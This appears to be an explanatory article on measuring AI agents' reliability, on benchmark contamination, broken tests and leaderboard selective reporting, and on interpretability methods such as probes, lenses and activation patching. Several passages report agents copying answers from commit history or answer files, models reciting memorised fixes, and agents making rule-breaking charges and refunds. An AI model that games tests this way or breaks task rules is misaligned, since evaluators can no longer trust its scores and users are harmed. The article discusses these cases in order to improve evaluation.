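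This has a visible effect only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran the Qwen3 235B test that produced 80 different texts in a thousand completions. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The team rewrote the routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all thousand completions matched, though generation was slower. Outsiders can make the same change when they run an open-weight model, but not when they use a closed one, because they don't control the server.

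Agents' results also vary because web pages change between runs, simulated customers phrase things differently, and a different early search can alter every later step. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't allow that setting, so they ran at their defaults. Sampling settings, as well as the models' own stability, therefore affect comparisons of consistency between reasoning models and other models.

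### Changing the wording, the data format and the tools

The robustness metrics divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

Prompt robustness measures how well agents maintain their accuracy when instructions are reworded. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading agents lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where a request allows only a few valid actions, but several lost much more on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead to a different web search.

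Some of the rewordings may have changed the difficulty as well as the style. In the paper's example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One version names France and Paris, which removes two of the steps. A version that left out a detail would make the task harder, and either change would affect the score.

To test environment robustness, the researchers renamed data fields and changed date and number formats. To test fault robustness, they made tool calls fail. Most agents scored above 0.9 on both, and the researchers conclude that models handle real technical failures well. But the fault test was milder than it sounds, because most faults were resolved before they reached the agent. The software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, then retried up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries.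 By the published code, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned an error to the agent. The high scores show that agents cope with occasional errors, but the test did not cover long outages.

### Predictability and calibration

An agent that makes mistakes is easier to use if it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with the outcomes in three ways.

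Calibration measures how closely confidence ratings match accuracy on average. The software groups tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. If a coding agent states 90% confidence in a group of bug reports and 55% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 35 percentage points.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, so its ratings don't help users choose which answers to check.

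The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the mean of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The agent that always gives 80% scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.2² − 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.84. If it gave 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.98. The study uses only the Brier score for the predictability dimension.

Calibration ranged from 0.36 to 0.93 across the agents and was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and barely improved over time on GAIA. Every agent was overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, keeping only their most confident answers worked no better than keeping answers at random.

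Factuality tests apply similar ideas to short questions that systems answer without tools. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions with one short correct answer each, and marks responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third category matters because a test that scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests state a confidence threshold and set penalties to match. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and an abstention scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9. Pan and colleagues also treat noticing incomplete reasoning and asking for human review as reliable behaviour.

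### Safety

The study uses "safety" narrowly to mean the harm an agent does when it breaks a rule during an ordinary task. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with a violation, the researchers assign the worst one a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity weight of those violations.

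Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall average because rare disasters barely lower it. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the rest scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and averaging that with consistency or robustness would make the agent look excellent. They recommend treating safety as a limit that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

Recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. The language model GPT-4o identified the violations and rated their severity, and the researchers leave human validation to future work. They also convert its ratings leniently. GPT-4o's instructions define a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion counts ratings up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Even so, ten of the 15 agents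 in the tracker had an average severity of medium or worse on the tasks where they broke a rule. The finding that severe violations are rare needs checking by human judges before anyone relies on it.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots answer prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. It grades them by comparing their rate of unacceptable answers with that of reference models. For version 1.0, released in December 2024, MLCommons published the testing software, the standard for judging answers and a sample of 1,200 prompts. It kept the official test's 12,000 prompts secret, along with the combination of models that judges the answers. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but outsiders can run only the public sample and must trust MLCommons for the official grade.

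### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The study's main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy and only small gains in reliability. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and slight on GAIA. The tracker lists scores for every agent, so anyone can test how far the finding depends on the way the researchers combined them. Here are the averages for the five least and five most accurate agents:

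| Score | Range across 15 agents | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17–80% | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.69–0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.84–0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.43–0.84 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Safety, reported separately | 0.77–1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The overall score gives consistency, robustness and predictability equal weight. On a 100-point scale, the two groups differ by 12 points in reliability, compared with 44 in accuracy. Under any weighting of the three dimensions, the reliability difference stays between 5 and 25 points. Adding safety as a fourth equally weighted dimension changes the difference to 11 points, so the finding depends very little on GPT-4o's judgements. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also report in *New Paper* that they settled the list of metrics before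 running the experiments.

But a point of accuracy and a point of robustness aren't equivalent, because robustness was already close to its maximum. It is fairer to compare how much each score's shortfall from perfect shrinks. By this measure, consistency is the dimension that clearly lags. The more accurate group has 66% fewer failures, and its shortfall is 53% smaller for robustness, 57% smaller for predictability and only 20% smaller for consistency.

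Even the gain in predictability may mostly reflect the gain in accuracy. An agent that gives 90% confidence on every task has a Brier score of 0.43 when it solves 30% of them and 0.83 when it solves 80%, although its ratings don't help identify errors in either case. The agents' actual scores cover almost the same range. Discrimination avoids this problem, and on that metric the most accurate agent scored 0.54, tied for the lowest. The evidence for a lag is therefore strong for consistency and for recognising individual mistakes, but weaker for the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps such metrics separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing, which avoids the weighting problem.

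The agent software is a bigger uncertainty, since the study used only one program for each benchmark. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the university's own program. The researchers also found faults in their GAIA software. Agents could open a file that held the correct answer or find copies of the test online, and every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because of a missing component. A fault like the missing component raises an agent's consistency because the agent fails the same tasks every time. The team fixed these problems for the final results, but nobody has yet repeated the full study with different software.

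Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that agents based on language models are on course to become accurate enough for reliability to stop mattering. They say unattended, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They concede that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before.

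GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models in the tracker, were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs for the next generation of models on 100 programming tasks. The company Toptal built this benchmark and has released 24 of the tasks. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven models each attempted every task five times, and on 80 tasks no model earned full credit on all five attempts. Those 80 include both tasks that no model could solve and tasks that some models solved only occasionally. Toptal also chose tasks that are difficult for current models, so the count would probably be lower for everyday work.

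## Finding the faults in a benchmark

A task that no model passes may be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong, and the score doesn't show which. Rabanser and colleagues dropped nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks because they contained errors. Other faults inflate scores. A model may have seen the questions during training, a grader may accept work that the model never did, or a company may publish only the best of many attempts. Whether outsiders can detect these faults depends largely on what the model's developer and the benchmark's owner have published.

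### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is often an accident. Developers collect training text from the web by the terabyte, and some of it contains test questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified several reasons for this in *Infini-gram mini*. Some questions originally came from websites, while quiz sites and later benchmarks had copied others. Papers and blogs had quoted a few as examples, and some happened to match text that was already online.

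If the developer has published the training data, an outsider can search it for the benchmark's questions. Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so researchers build an index first. Infini-gram, a search engine from the University of Washington and Ai2, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a (position 6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5), nana (3). The two entries that start with "ana" are next to each other, so the software can count them by finding where that block begins and ends. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

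In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens from four open collections, including the Pile, on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. Anyone can search for phrases on a public website. Counting a phrase in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs 3.5 times as much disk space as the text. The later version, Infini-gram mini, compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text but is slower, taking up to 25 seconds to count a passage of 1,000 characters.

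Xu and colleagues used the newer tool to search 46 terabytes of text for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

η = pieces found somewhere in the text / all pieces.

They called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80% and "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%. These are the percentages of dirty questions for six of the benchmarks:

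| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Web crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC, harder part | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench, software repairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

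Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty questions they found in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text made for pre-training, and about 85% appeared with the correct answer. In MMLU, 27.7% of the questions are dirty. A model that would otherwise get 60% of MMLU right would score 71% if it had memorised the answers to all of them (0.277 + 0.723 × 0.6 = 0.71). Xu and colleagues did not measure the real effect, which is probably smaller because models don't memorise everything they train on. Researchers with a fully open model can compare its scores on clean and dirty questions, but the dirty ones may also be easier, because people write more about familiar topics.

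The highest percentage in the study is 40.1%, for the reading test SQuAD in DCLM-baseline, but that search covered the passages and not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so finding one on the web doesn't mean the answers were there too. GSM8K's percentage fell from 5.5% to 0.8% within a month because each crawl covers different pages. This makes it hard to see a trend in the last two columns, though a developer who pools many crawls will collect the questions from all of them.

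The search also misses reworded questions. Suppose a question yields 30 pieces and a quiz site has changed one word in the middle. A piece of 50 characters spans eight or nine words, so about nine pieces no longer match, η falls to 70%, and the question counts as suspicious instead of dirty. Changing a few more words would make the question count as "clean", although a model could still learn the answer from the reworded copy.

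### Looking for contamination in closed models

Outsiders can check only indirectly whether a closed model has trained on a benchmark, for example by testing whether it reproduces text that it would be unlikely to produce otherwise. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each problem's number, description, tests and original fix, then had 15 turns to elicit details of the problem from the model being tested. A separate model judged how much new information that model revealed.

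For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a problem's number and produced the problem's description and the fix, including the line numbers.

GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a second judge to check for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI did not report how many problems were affected. Reciting a repair is strong evidence that a model trained on it, but a model that can't recite a repair exactly may still have benefited from seeing it in training.

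These results seem to conflict with the table, where only 0.2% of SWE-bench problems were dirty in either 2025 crawl. This is probably because the two checks covered different things. Xu and colleagues searched web text for the problem descriptions, while the repairs are in the projects' public code, which many AI developers use for training. A search for contamination therefore has to cover all of a model's training data, including the code, rather than just a collection of web pages that resembles it.

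Another indirect check compares a model's scores on questions written before and after its developer collected the training data. A sharp drop on the newer questions suggests memorisation, provided they aren't harder.

### Wrong answers and broken tests

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a repair that passes a set of hidden tests. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, so other repairs that work equally well may fail. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

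In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a review of 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the description left open. For example, the tests for one problem from Pylint, a program that checks code, require a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this function, so a working repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the original programmer had repaired three at once, and the tests check all three.

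The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI picked them because a strong model had trouble with them, so the figure is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The other 362 problems did not get the same review. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If no model could fairly pass those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

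Contamination makes broken tests harder to notice, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that the tests require but the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django, the project being fixed, had added the parameter around version 4.1.

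OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents examined each flagged task, then a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks got no close review, so the estimate leaves out any faults that the filter missed.

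Anyone could have done this audit, because the tasks are public. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, is mostly private. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, it changed or removed 19 of 50.

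These percentages show that expert review leaves many errors in place, but they don't show which benchmark is worst. Epoch counted every problem in the full set that it corrected or removed, whereas OpenAI counted faults among tasks that a model had failed or a filter had flagged. Both organisations used AI models to find errors that human reviewers had missed, and outsiders could do the same with any public benchmark.

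### Graders that accept unfinished work

A test can also be too easy to pass. In 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the fault the engineers picked most often was low test coverage, which means that an incomplete repair could pass. The AI agents had found this fault in only 4.1% of tasks, so a fully automatic audit would have missed many of these cases.

The scores on SWE-bench Pro also suggest that models were passing broken tasks. The best result on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks, so if 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. It might have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original repair or done incomplete work that still passed the tests, all of which count equally towards the score.

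Some agents find the answer in their working environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the commit history, the record of changes stored with a project's code. The Princeton researchers had a similar problem with GAIA, where agents could open a file that contained the answer.

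Audits of agent benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 found graders that would pass an agent that did nothing. This can happen when the grader checks only the final state of a database. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that crashes at the start passes just as one that explains the rule does.

An evaluator can catch many of these faults before testing any model. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero. The reference solution should pass, and deliberately incomplete versions of it should fail. The agent should not be able to access answer files or later versions of the code. Reading the logs by hand, as Abbas and colleagues do, can catch some of the rest. Adding tests can block more incomplete work, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will reject a valid solution, as in the Pylint example.

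### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote and has no answer key. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also used for sports rankings. If two models have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the chance that the first one wins is

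1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

Companies can enter unreleased models under false names and don't have to publish the results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

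"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest rating inflates the score. A measured rating is the true rating plus some error, and the highest of several ratings probably has an upward error. If a company enters ten identical copies of a model and each rating has a standard error of 11 points, the highest will be about 17 points above the true rating on average.

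The researchers tried this with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that is allowed to keep the higher score benefits from the noise.

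The two sides disagree more seriously about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores themselves, and the simulation indeed can't show how large the gain is on the real site. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as visitors cast new votes.

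New votes remove the luck from a model's score, but a company still gains by choosing between versions that really differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena thinks it is good to help companies find their best model, but the version Arena's visitors prefer may not be the best one for other work, or even the one the company releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version tuned to please human judges, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did much worse when it entered the Arena.

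Companies also get data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The two sides were mostly counting different things. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To test whether the data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment does show that a developer can train for this style of test, but not how much such training would raise a rating on the Arena itself.

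Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had practically stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models without announcing it, while officially listing only 47 as retired. But companies can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Arena has not agreed to the researchers' main demand, that it publish every score, so readers of the leaderboard still can't tell how many versions a company tried before releasing the one shown.

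### Whether to publish the test

People who build benchmarks have to decide how much to publish. The case that no choice is entirely satisfactory has four premises:

1. Even careful authors leave errors in a benchmark.
2. Outsiders can find the errors only if they can read the questions, answers and tests.
3. Text that anyone can read on the web tends to end up in training data.
4. A model trained on test items can score well on them without the skill that the test should measure.

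It follows that publishing a test helps people to correct it but makes its scores less trustworthy.

The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath strongly support the first premise. The second is true of outsiders, but a test's owner can also look for errors, as Epoch AI did. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems, so readers have to take any corrections to the other 326 on trust. The third premise is less certain. HellaSwag came out in 2019, and Xu and colleagues found none of the 1,000 questions they sampled from it in any of the collections. Perhaps few sites copied the questions, or the copies differed too much for an exact search to find them. On the fourth, OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't say how much more likely. The conclusion therefore holds as a tendency, and some tests lose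 their value much faster than others.

Benchmark authors have tried several compromises:

| Compromise | How it limits contamination | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private test split | The owner publishes a few examples and keeps the rest | Outside checks of most questions and answers |
| Refreshed questions | New questions appear after the model's training | Easy comparison with older scores, and time to find errors |
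| Marker strings | Developers filter out documents that contain a unique string | Protection against copies without the string |
| Generated variants | A program changes the details for each test | Tasks that don't fit a template |

A private test is no longer entirely private once its owner runs it on a closed model, because the questions go to the developer's servers and the owner has to rely on the developer's promise not to train on them. The owner can test an open-weight model on its own machine without showing the questions to anyone. A developer can also get access by funding a test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to part of it. Independent evaluators have trouble with private tests too. Abbas and colleagues found it difficult to get results on them because each research group restricts access in its own way, and they call for a shared,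 trusted procedure.

Refreshing a benchmark's questions gives only temporary protection. AIME, an American mathematics contest, has new problems every year. The 2024 problems were too new to be in the older collections, but three of the 30 were in the crawl of January 2025. Fresh sets also tend to be small. A score of 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so a change from one year to the next could easily be due to chance. It could just as easily be due to a harder set of problems.

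A marker string, also called a canary, is a long random sequence that benchmark authors put in every file. OpenAI recommends that developers filter their training data strictly for such strings, and that authors also put their files behind a password. Markers also help detect contamination, because a model that can complete the sequence has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. If the training data is published, a single search will find the marker. But people who copy a question to a quiz site or quote it in a paper usually leave the marker out.

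To generate variants of a question, an author writes a template such as "Sara has x pencils and gives away y". A model that has memorised the answer for 12 and 5 will fail with 15 and 6 unless it can subtract. The author must make sure y is never larger than x, because a mistake in the template affects every question made from it. Larger numbers can also make a question harder, so two models may need the same set of variants for a fair comparison. The method works well for arithmetic and simple logic, but it is much less useful for a software repair or a research problem, where changing the details may mean writing and checking a new task.

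Benchmark authors who regularly replace their questions can publish each old set. Outsiders can look for errors in it and, if the same people wrote the current set in the same way, estimate how many errors the current set contains. By then, though, developers and customers will already have relied on the old scores.

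## Reading and changing what happens inside a model

Even a benchmark with no errors would show only which answers a model gets right, not how it reached them. Anyone with the model's weights can investigate how it reached an answer by recording its activations and changing some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### Recording activations

Many researchers learn these methods on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. With 124 million parameters, it is small enough to run on a laptop. It has 12 layers, and its residual stream after each layer is a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" has 14 tokens, so the residual stream across all 12 layers contains 14 × 12 × 768 = 129,024 numbers.

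A researcher records activations by attaching a hook, a short function that the software runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its calculation. The hook receives the activations and can save a copy or return different numbers for the rest of the model to use. Researchers can therefore use much the same software to read activations and to change them.

### Reading a property with a probe

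A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of the input from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 keeps track of which of two names comes up again later in a sentence. They collect sentences of both kinds, record the vector h at the last token in one layer, and fit a vector w and a constant b in

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

so that p is close to 1 when the first name is repeated and close to 0 when the second is. If the probe also works on sentences with new names, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to look for sentence length, grammatical categories and much else, as Barez and colleagues recount.

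A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information detected. GPT-2, for example, might contain information about the repeated name that no later layer uses.

The probe may also have learned the property from its own training data instead of finding it in the model. Activations usually contain enough information to identify the word the model is reading, so a flexible probe for nouns and verbs can memorise that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, whatever the model has learned about grammar. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it scored 96% on real grammar and 90% on random labels (hypothetical figures), the 96% would be weak evidence that the model represents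 grammar. A simpler probe that scored 94% and 60% would be much better evidence.

### Decoding activations into words

Probes can find only properties that researchers thought to look for. A lens instead translates an activation into a list of words from the model's vocabulary, without labelled examples.

It uses the model's last step. The model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and together these vectors form a matrix W_U. The model rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by W_U, which gives each token a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total. The logit lens applies this last step to the residual stream h of an earlier layer:

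logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The logit lens works only if the middle layers represent a word in the same direction as the output does, and often they don't. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The "tuned lens" corrects for this mismatch by training a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

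Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic developed and released. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would move if someone slightly changed each number in layer ℓ. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts, over all positions t in each prompt, and over each position t′ from t onwards:

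J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In a model whose vectors have only two numbers, the output vector for "spider" could be (1, 0), while layer 5 represents spiders as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens takes the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first applies the Jacobian J_ℓ, which includes the swap and turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), so "spider" gets a score of 1. If J_ℓ changes nothing, the two lenses are the same.

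In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out any steps, and the top word in the lens was "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public assessment Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why the Jacobian lens can work better than a trained translation such as the tuned lens. The tuned lens learns what usually follows from an activation, so it may show associations that the model has not yet computed. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing. The reviewer still expects false positives and missed concepts, because one average over ordinary text is a crude approximation. Each lens direction also stands for a single token, while many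 ideas need several. Gurnee and colleagues say the results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

The Jacobian lens also did badly in one test on GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token for 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested, and in the early layers the Jacobian lens typically gave it a rank in the thousands. The test favours the logit lens because the Jacobian lens also covers words the model may produce later. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare both lenses before relying on either in a small model.

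### Patching the sentence about John and Mary

Probes and lenses show what information an activation contains. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers replace the activation with one from another input, a technique called activation patching.

GPT-2 usually continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model does this, using thousands of similar sentences with random names, places and objects. A counterfactual sentence changes only the giver, so the right answer to "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" is "John".

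The researcher measures the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.55 on the original kind of sentence. A difference of 3.55 in a single sentence would make "Mary" about 35 times (e^3.55) as probable as "John". The average for the counterfactual should be about −3.55, since the counterfactual is the same task with the names exchanged.

The patch replaces the outputs of a few attention heads. Attention in each layer of GPT-2 small consists of 12 heads, which work side by side, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had found four heads, two in the eighth layer and two in the ninth, that carry information to the last word, "to". The experiment has four steps:

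1. Run the counterfactual sentence and save the outputs of the four heads.
2. Run the original sentence up to those heads.
3. Replace their outputs with the saved ones and let the model finish.
4. Compute Mary's logit minus John's again.

The average fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so GPT-2 now favoured "John", although the text it had read still pointed to "Mary". The change of 6.71 is about 95% of the difference between the two sentences' normal results.

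Wang and colleagues then took the four outputs from other kinds of sentences to find out what information they carry. The figures below are their averages, and each sentence is an example of its kind:

| Sentence that supplies the outputs | Repeated name | Its first position | Mary's logit minus John's |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary went, John gave (no change) | John | First | 3.55 |
| Tom and Anna went, Tom gave | Another name | First | 2.45 |
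| Mary and John went, Mary gave | Mary | First | 1.77 |
| Mary and John went, John gave | John | Second | −0.99 |
| Anna and Tom went, Tom gave | Another name | Second | −1.96 |
| John and Mary went, Mary gave | Mary | Second | −3.16 |

Changing only the position of the repeated name lowers the difference by 4.54, while changing only the name lowers it by 1.78. The heads therefore mostly pass on a position, roughly "ignore the first name", rather than the name itself. The counterfactual in the last row reverses the answer but doesn't, on its own, show whether the position or the name matters more.

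### What a change in the logit difference proves

The patch is strong evidence that these four outputs largely determine which name GPT-2 favours in sentences of this type, but it doesn't show that the four heads compute the answer. Wang and colleagues found that earlier heads detect the repetition, and patching those heads had at least 88% of the effect. Later heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

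A part of a model can be important even if disabling it changes the output only slightly. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

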